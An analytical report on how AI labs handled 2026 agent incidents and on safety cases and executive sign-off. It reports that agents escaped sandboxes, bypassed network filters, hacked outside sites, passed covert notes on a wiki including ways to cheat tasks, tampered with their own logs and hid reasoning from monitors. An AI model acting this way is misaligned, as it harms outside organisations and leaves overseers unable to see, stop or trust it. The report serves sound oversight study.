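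The rules will cover both what employees notice and what monitors detect. They will specify which teams must respond and who can pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Much of this was still at the planning stage in August.

The monitoring had changed more. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and check its actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. After the page, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before the test is paused, so an agent could keep running for an hour after detection even if everyone meets these targets. OpenAI was also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered the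 page.

Under the new 30-minute rule, staff need a reason to continue a run, whereas on 27 June they seem to have looked for a reason to stop and found none that satisfied them. The alert that day was genuine, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. However, a busy responder might call an alert false when the event was real but seemed harmless, which would let the run continue.

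### The test on 20 September

Less than a month after OpenAI described these rules, another model reached the internet. It was working on a search task without internet access when it got past a network filter. It sent an outside chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In its safety case for the training run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and monitoring did detect this one.

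This time, an employee was looking at the alert within 18 minutes, according to Vesti.bg's *OpenAI спря обучението на AI след като модел "избяга*, a Bulgarian article that relays a report from the technology site TechSpot. In the spring and summer, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the breach. But the automatic stop failed, and staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. If the alert was one of the most severe and nobody could show that it was false, they missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

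NDTV Profit did not report what staff did in that time, and the right remedy depends on why the run continued. If the employee assumed that the automatic stop had worked, the alert system should show whether a run has actually ended. If she was waiting for permission, OpenAI needed to make clear who could stop a run. If she tried to stop it and could not, she needed better tools.

Senior people acted once the warning reached them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and stopped evaluating them and using them with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the company's earlier security improvements were insufficient. That is a fair judgement of containment, but the process for getting the monitor's warnings to a person had clearly improved.

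One detected escape does not show how many others the monitors miss. Kahn also reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about it. If the agent did try, either the monitors missed the attempt or OpenAI knew and had not disclosed it.

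### The wiki incident

From 24 May, OpenAI's agents also used a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers as a message board. They left roughly 17,000 posts, sharing answers and ways to cheat on their tasks. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, browsing as a person would. The posts stopped the next day.

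The Nightingale Collective, the outside researchers who reconstructed these events, concluded that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut it down. Their evidence, including the dates, came from the wiki's own records rather than from OpenAI. If they are right, around 22 June someone at the company considered this use of a message board serious enough to stop. Five days later, on-call staff found agents using another message board and let them continue. By 5 July, leaders still did not know what such messages meant. The wiki's visitors may have belonged to the team that saw the behaviour in late May, so it is unclear how many separate groups knew about it.

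OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in early September, about 11 weeks after those visits. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial does not settle whether executives had.

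The company explained that it had classed the episode as misalignment, which it had historically treated "largely as a research question" and described in its research publications. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection.

The same classification may also have affected who heard about the behaviour inside OpenAI. Researchers who see agents passing notes may decide to study them, while the security staff who could stop the run never hear about it. OpenAI has not said that this happened in late May, but it would explain how one team could see the behaviour while the leaders responsible for security were still unaware of it six weeks later.

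Outsiders who asked directly also learned little. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the EU deadline. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

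### OpenAI's policy on reporting misalignment

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. So an engineer who sees something odd can report it to senior leaders even if it does not look like a security problem.

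Investigators place each case in one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review, have no fixed deadline.

OpenAI publicly described the incident of 20 September within five business days, meeting its shortest target. But that case was relatively simple, and the model had done little outside the company. The wiki incident would probably have gone on the slow track, because it affected an outsider and involved thousands of posts. The policy is therefore weakest for the incidents that outsiders most need to know about. Requiring OpenAI to publish the basic facts by a set date, even if the investigation continues, would fix this. Such a rule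 would resemble the EU Code's short first notice followed by updates.

OpenAI released six reports with the policy and warned that they were not a complete account. The earliest case was from October 2025. In another case, from April 2026, agents that were meant to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. A month later, agents began leaving messages on the shared server. If staff had noticed the April case at the time and told the security team, the messages in May might have looked like part of a pattern.

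CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders publicised them. Under the new disclosure policy, OpenAI still chooses what to publish. Outsiders can test the policy only when they find an incident themselves, as the Nightingale Collective did.

### Breaches that came to light months later

After July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. According to Kahn, some affected government websites in the United States and Australia. On 23 September, Fortune covered an OpenAI agent's hack of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had by then reported no agent activity later than 20 July, so the hack was at least nine weeks old.

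A gap like that can have two causes. If OpenAI found the hack only when it searched old logs, its monitors and staff had missed it. If it knew earlier, it was slow to tell people. Better monitoring would help with the first problem and a disclosure deadline with the second. A company should therefore publish the date of an incident and the date an employee first learned of it.

Anthropic also disclosed its breaches late. On 30 July it said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express adds that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

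The delay of up to three months suggests that Anthropic found at least the oldest breach by going back through its records. It announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's accident may have prompted the search. Such a review doesn't rely on an engineer recognising a problem and being willing to report it, and it can show a lab how much its staff and monitors missed. But it came too late to prevent the April break-in, and OpenAI's published account doesn't show a comparable review under way in June. Labs would benefit more from reviewing a sample of old runs every few weeks than from waiting for an accident to prompt a review.

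### Reporting or monitoring

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents the breach as one in which people at OpenAI had warnings for about six weeks and did not use them well. If so, better rules for reporting and escalation could have prevented the breach. Forlini emphasises monitoring instead, because OpenAI's systems failed to tell the researchers running the tests what the agents were doing. On that reading, what staff had said in May mattered less because nobody was monitoring the agents in July.

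The best evidence for the monitoring view is OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the breach, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests.

That is plausible, but while investigating, the company used what it had learned from the incident to make a monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. It did not have that advantage in July. The company does not say how much this work helped the monitors behind its claim. A monitor tuned on a known attack will probably do worse on an unfamiliar one.

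Future models may also be harder to monitor. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In July, some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Even a perfect alert would not have guaranteed that a run would stop. On 27 June a monitor worked, but staff let the run continue. On 20 September the monitor and the first responder were both quick, but the run continued for hours. Monitoring can warn someone without relying on an engineer to have the courage to speak up, but the company still has to classify the warning correctly and be able to act on it.

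An immediate stop on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either. OpenAI could have repaired the server and resumed the tests a few days later. It did this in July, and the agents later escaped through a different flaw. Someone had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was the problem, and the team that saw it in late May was in the best position to report it. If the team had escalated the problem then, OpenAI might have changed the training before the agents had weeks of practice.

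The missing monitors were also partly a result of the reporting failure. OpenAI had monitors it could have used on these tests, and a leader who knew on 7 July that agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May would have had a strong reason to switch the monitors on before restarting. We cannot know that a leader would have done so, especially since monitoring costs money and the tests were routine. But the reporting failure seems to explain more of the breach than the missing monitors do, provided that "reporting" includes deciding how serious a warning is and telling the person who approves the restart. A rule that only required employees to report what they saw would not have been enough.

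A simple calculation shows how the two remedies work together. Let r be the chance that a warning from staff leads to an order to stop, m the chance that a monitor's alert does, and s the chance that the order actually stops the run in time. If r and m are independent, the chance of a timely stop is

s × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − m)]

If r is 0.5, m is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the chance is 0.45. Either perfect monitoring or perfect reporting would raise it only to 0.50, because half of the orders would still fail. Raising s to 0.9 instead would bring the chance to 0.81. These values are invented, but s was the weak factor on 20 September. A lab can measure s fairly easily by ordering harmless runs to stop, without warning the staff on call, and timing how long each takes to stop.

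## Safety cases: whether writing the argument changes the decision

The safety case for OpenAI's training run of 20 September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When the model did reach it, an engineer who knew the safety case could have seen at once that part of the argument for continuing the run no longer held, even though the model had done little harm.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from test results or a checklist of good practice because the writers of a safety case must explain why the evidence is sufficient. A lab can run every test on its list without anyone asking whether a model that passes them is safe.

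### How a safety case is built

In a safety case, the writers start with a main claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide it into smaller claims that together imply it, and support each one with evidence. They also list their assumptions and the conditions that would invalidate the argument.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the developer must show that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming this by observation would take about 30 million years, because after n years without such an event, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. The sketch relies instead on the argument that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for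 some further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case.

In a smaller, invented example, a lab wants 200 of its engineers to use a new coding agent for three months. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of interfering with a system it has no permission to touch.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption and its owner | The claim stops holding if |
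|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent cannot reach the internet | Staff playing the attacker failed to get out in 60 attempts | Network settings stay as tested (head of infrastructure) | Anyone finds an unapproved connection or changes the settings |
| 2. A monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to leave the workspace | It caught all 60 attempts that staff planted | Real attempts resemble the planted ones (head of monitoring) | A log review finds a missed attempt, or the agent gets an update |
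| 3. Staff can stop every copy within five minutes | They did so in ten surprise drills | The list of running copies is complete (on-call manager) | A drill fails, or an unlisted copy turns up |
| 4. A person checks the agent's code before the company uses it | Every change has a recorded approval | Reviewers read what they approve (engineering manager) | Reviewers approve faults that staff have planted |

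The engineer whose overnight test reached the internet could refute claim 1 with one line from her log if the agent ran on the same network. She would not have to show that the model meant harm or that anyone was hurt. She can find the name of the person to tell in the table.

Claim 4 can be challenged in a different way. If an engineer notices that colleagues are approving 500-line changes in 40 seconds, the evidence of those approvals is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

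The numbers need the same scrutiny. If a barrier or a monitor failed one time in 20, it would get through 60 trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so 5 per cent is a reasonable upper limit for each. Suppose there is also an even chance that the agent makes a serious attempt to get out during the three months. The chance of an undetected escape is then

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125

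or about 0.1 per cent, well within the limit. But this assumes that the barrier and the monitor fail independently. If half of the ways past the barrier also blind the monitor, the chance of the monitor missing an escape rises from 0.05 to 0.525, and the total becomes 1.3 per cent. The top claim is now false, although every test result is the same. Independence should therefore be in the table as a separate assumption, with an owner.

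Planted attempts may also differ from real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. In the example, a similar discovery would remove the support for claim 2.

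To approve the agent's use, a manager must then sign a statement that the four claims have enough support, that he accepts the remaining risk, and that use will stop if any condition in the last column occurs. If he wants to continue after the engineer's discovery, he must explain in writing why the other three claims are enough.

### How the writing should change behaviour

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues would treat a system as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Thiokol worked under the same expectation until the evening before the *Challenger* launch, when its engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. A written case cannot prevent such a reversal, but it makes the reversal easier to see.

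Writing a safety case also exposes missing evidence. A team can discuss a monitor for months, assuming someone has tested it, and discover that nobody has only when an author has to list the evidence.

Naming an owner for each assumption should help a warning reach the right person. When OpenAI's on-call staff found agents exchanging messages on 27 June, they could have checked whether any approval depended on those agents being isolated, and told whoever had vouched for that assumption. But an owner may have a motive to avoid bad news about their assumption, so someone else should be able to declare it false.

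### Piper Alpha and offshore oil

Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, as Feakins and colleagues note. The best-known safety case regime was a response to an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental. The explosion, on 6 July 1988, killed 167 people.

The day shift on Piper Alpha had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that night, workers who didn't know the valve was missing started the first one, and gas escaped and exploded. The heat then burst the high-pressure gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. One neighbouring platform kept pumping oil for about an hour.

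Occidental had a permit system that should have told the night shift about the valve, but staff did not follow it properly. Consultants had also warned the company what a long fire fed by the gas pipelines could do to the platform, but managers thought such a fire too unlikely to plan for. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report, including that every operator analyse its own major hazards and submit a safety case. He saw this mainly as a way for a company to satisfy itself that it was safe, and only secondly to satisfy a regulator.

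The government made safety cases a legal requirement in 1992. An operator could not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over from the energy department, accepted its case. The operator had to show, among other things, that workers would have a refuge that could withstand fire and smoke long enough for them to escape. An operator would now have to respond to a consultant's warning about a pipeline fire, because the Executive would not accept a case that didn't deal with such fires.

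Companies spent heavily on refuges and fire protection in these years, and at least some of that spending probably resulted from having to write safety cases. But the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from that of other reforms. In 1989, before the safety-case rules existed, the government directly ordered operators to fit emergency valves on pipelines, which addressed one of the main reasons Piper Alpha burned as it did.

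The number of disasters doesn't show whether the rules worked either. No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened in British waters in the 30 years after the rules took effect. But if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average and the rules had no effect, there would still be a 30 per cent chance (e^(−30/25)) of none in 30 years.

Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate. It found that the upkeep of safety-critical equipment varied widely and that engineers in some companies had lost influence to a worrying degree. An accepted case did not guarantee working equipment, but it did help inspectors, because operators had identified the equipment that safety depended on.

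Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Practitioners know the work well, but many of them also make a living from it, which may bias their judgment.

### The Nimrod

In the worst documented failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

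BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, had worked on a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team was the customer, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The case should have identified the danger from the duct, and Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the project largely as paperwork. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and its staff did not tell the customer. The Ministry of Defence's team, which had delegated the project without enough oversight, signed the work off. QinetiQ supported the decision without checking the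 analysis properly. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which had drawn the ministry's attention away from airworthiness.

Each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the careful reading. The handover meetings would probably have gone differently if someone had asked what share of the hazards was still open.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone to the danger, but the fleet kept flying with a similar hazard. The safety case seems to have influenced decisions by giving managers a reason to stop looking for hazards.

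He recommended that military aircraft have a strong independent regulator and that named individuals be accountable for airworthiness. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start with what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment, with no more paperwork than the risk justified. The ministry created the regulator, but Feakins and colleagues report that it considered and rejected risk cases.

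### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read doubtful evidence the same way. This confirmation bias can affect honest people too. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system was unsafe instead.

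This bias can make test results almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a safe model passes each test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 80 per cent. If a team runs ten tests and the model passes all ten, that result is 5.6 times as likely from the safe model (0.60 against 0.11). Suppose instead that the team runs 20 tests and writes up ten that the model passed, having found reasons to think the other ten were badly designed. Either kind of model would almost certainly pass at least ten of the 20, so a reader learns almost nothing from the document, even though it looks the same as in the first case.

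Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can correct the bias. The Nimrod case showed that this helps only if the reviewer does the work. The reviewer also needs to see the ten tests left out of the finished document, and would have difficulty finding them from that document alone.

Another reply is to include the doubts in the argument. Some safety engineers list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and become more confident in the claim only as they rule these out. For the claim that the monitor catches escape attempts, one defeater would be that the agent can edit its own logs. The writers of the safety case must either show that the agent can't do this or leave the doubt visible to the person who signs.

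A safety case can also start from hazards. It lists the ways the system could cause harm, then shows how each one is controlled. This meets much of Leveson's objection, because the work begins with a search for possible harms, but it depends on how complete the list is. The Nimrod safety case had a list of hazards too. The list is harder to complete for AI, since OpenAI's agents behaved in July in ways that fitted none of the usual categories.

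Leveson's objection seems right about authors who work alone under a deadline. The replies show ways a lab could reduce the bias, but all of these ways take time, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to drop them first.

### From other industries to AI

Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that frontier developers write a safety case before each major decision, have it independently reviewed, and give it to the people making the decision. They admitted that methods were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate the safety of much more dangerous systems. The proposal has influenced policies and research. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to this line of research in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme. None of these examples involves a lab calling off a launch.

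Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, argued in 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation, engineers begin a safety case with the design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. AI researchers mostly propose to write one when the model is finished, and then argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of thousands of earlier engineering decisions, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

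The timing of a safety case affects whether it can change a decision. By the time a model is ready for launch, the company has spent the money to build it, and customers may be waiting. A serious objection then means cancelling the launch. If the author raises it before training, the lab might only need to change some of the training tasks. Feakins and colleagues warn that late safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company has already decided.

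They also argue that the usual justification for AI safety cases, that other dangerous industries use them, holds only if AI labs adopt those industries' techniques. That is a good point about precedent, but an AI lab cannot copy aviation completely. Engineers choose the shape of a wing and can calculate its strength, whereas much of a model's behaviour emerges in training without anyone choosing it. Even a lab that documented every training decision would have to rely heavily on tests.

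Others doubt that labs should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks gathered throughout development. The two sides partly agree, since both object to a document that starts from its conclusion.

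### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about sabotage, in which a model uses its access to undermine the people it works for. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for models above a certain capability level. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

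The company tried this out in a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, published in October 2025. The report concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The argument rested partly on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and partly on its limited ability to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. An internal team and METR, the evaluation organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the report. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning, and published its review.

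That is better than the Nimrod's review in one important respect, because outsiders could read the reviewer's objections. But the report could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. Anthropic presented the report as a pilot, so this was not a failure by the company's own standard. It published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month that model launched. Anthropic does not appear to have published any example of a launch that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of the findings in a sabotage report.

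The reports may have changed smaller decisions. An author who needs evidence that a monitor works may ask for a new test, and an engineer may repair the monitor before anyone writes about it. The finished report would then describe only the working monitor.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI moved the safety argument earlier, into training. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

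This partly answers the criticism that AI safety cases come too late. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would not apply to the coding agent in the example above. In November, OpenAI described a broader system that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release.

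OpenAI's process includes several of the replies to Leveson. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that someone other than the author must look for flaws in the case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. A senior leader is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case.

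The veto could matter more than the document, because it lets the head of safety stop a training run even if every other executive wants it to continue. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, safety leaders could only advise on a launch. She might not use the veto, since blocking a run could delay the company by months and she works for the same chief executive as everyone else. OpenAI described the guidelines as best practices that it was still putting in place, and no law requires them.

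Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. He wanted attempted misbehavior by a model to count as an incident even when something prevented it. He also worried about relying on a list of known risks, because a sufficiently capable model might do something not on the list.

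It is difficult to find a decision that these safety cases changed. OpenAI made several cautious decisions in 2026, but some came before the guidelines and others had a simpler explanation.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also paused many jobs involving its Astra model until they met a stricter security standard. Both decisions put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, which is the main purpose of a safety case. But OpenAI made them more than a month before it published its guidelines, in response to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

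After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This is the best candidate for a decision that a safety case changed, since an assumption in one had just proved false. But OpenAI had also paused training in August after a much more serious escape, so it might well have done the same in September without the safety case. It published the guidelines during the September pause, which suggests that the incident influenced the guidelines at least as much as the guidelines influenced the response to it. OpenAI has not said whether it required a completed safety case before it restarted.

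OpenAI also withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Those results would belong in a safety case, but she did not give one as the reason for withholding the model, and the results could have led to the same decision without a written argument.

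OpenAI made the most direct claim in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), where it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and that "these requirements slow the pace of model releases". If releases have slowed, the reason could be that staff found and fixed dangers, or only that writing the safety cases took time. OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, but did not say that a safety case had led to that decision.

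David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. Those reports were not safety cases for training, but he had seen through them how safety documents affect launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

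Jasmine Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme, lost her job around the time the company published its guidelines. She and two other dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, warned in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whichever account is right, written dissent depends on employees feeling safe to speak. An employee who thinks a harsh dissent could end her career will probably write a mild one, and the form will look complete whether or not she held back.

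Outsiders may find it easier to be blunt. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
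- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims would work well as the sub-claims of a safety case, and an independent team will try to find out whether they are true. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. So if an engineer tells Apollo that a claim is false, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

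By December OpenAI was proposing that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed an agreed level of capability. It left open who would enforce this and what governments would do. Without an enforcer, a company that wanted to proceed would decide whether its own safety argument was good enough.

A lab could test whether its safety cases change decisions with fairly little extra work. Each person with a veto over a training run would record whether they would approve it, and on what conditions, before anyone writes the case and again after reading the case and the dissent. If nobody's answer changed in 20 runs, the documents probably add little to the approval decision. They might still be useful earlier, because engineers who know they will have to defend a monitor may build a better one. The lab should therefore also record which safeguards the team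 added while writing the case.

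## Risk reports and sign-off by executives and boards

A veto over a training run is useful only if the person who holds it knows roughly what the engineers know. Frontier developers therefore send senior people risk reports, and some of those people have to approve the reports by name. Executives who have approved a report can hardly claim later that nobody told them about the danger, but they can still decide to go ahead.

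### Who writes the report and who can overrule it

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The group can recommend approving a launch, running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the group receives and of its reasoning. Employees, including engineers who tested the model, can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material.

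The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made it an independent committee in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release, but most of what it knows comes from the company's leaders, who brief it on the safety tests for major releases. In early July 2026 those leaders did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, so no committee member could have asked them about it.

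A member with technical knowledge may at least ask better questions. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The committee covers the whole of OpenAI, but Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

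Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and other staff check it for gaps and weak reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of the directors.

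Sending directors the engineers' comments is a good idea, since a warning can be lost in a summary, as happened at NASA with the cold O-rings. A director at Anthropic should be able to read the engineers' objections in full, but these normally arrive after the decision has been made.

Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The board and the Trust must both approve a report only if that argument plays a major role in the decision. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was "major", so the two people who would otherwise decide alone probably make that judgement. They could avoid the extra vote by resting their case on a different argument.

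At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete report, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Before July, everyone with that clearance was supposed to get the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. That concern is reasonable, but with fewer people reading the complete report, someone is less likely to notice a wrong claim.

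Length is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 65 pages on misaligned models and a summary of findings of about four pages. A busy director will probably read only the summary, where a weak step in the argument is hardest to see.

At Google DeepMind, several bodies share the work. A Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility, checks projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads an AGI Safety Council that studies the risks of much more capable systems. Its role is to make recommendations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). An AGI Futures Council brings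 together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Directors who meet with managers may hear of a problem sooner than directors who wait for a report. With four bodies involved, though, it could be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible for a warning. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, adding lower capability levels to spot less extreme risks earlier. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed those levels but called the new section on governance thin.

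| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment on the draft; sometimes outsiders | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust | Launch Review forum |
| What directors get | Briefings on major releases | The report, the decision and staff comments | Seats for some Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council |
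| What other staff may see | A summary on request | The full report for at least 200; a lightly redacted one for others with clearance | Unclear from public descriptions |

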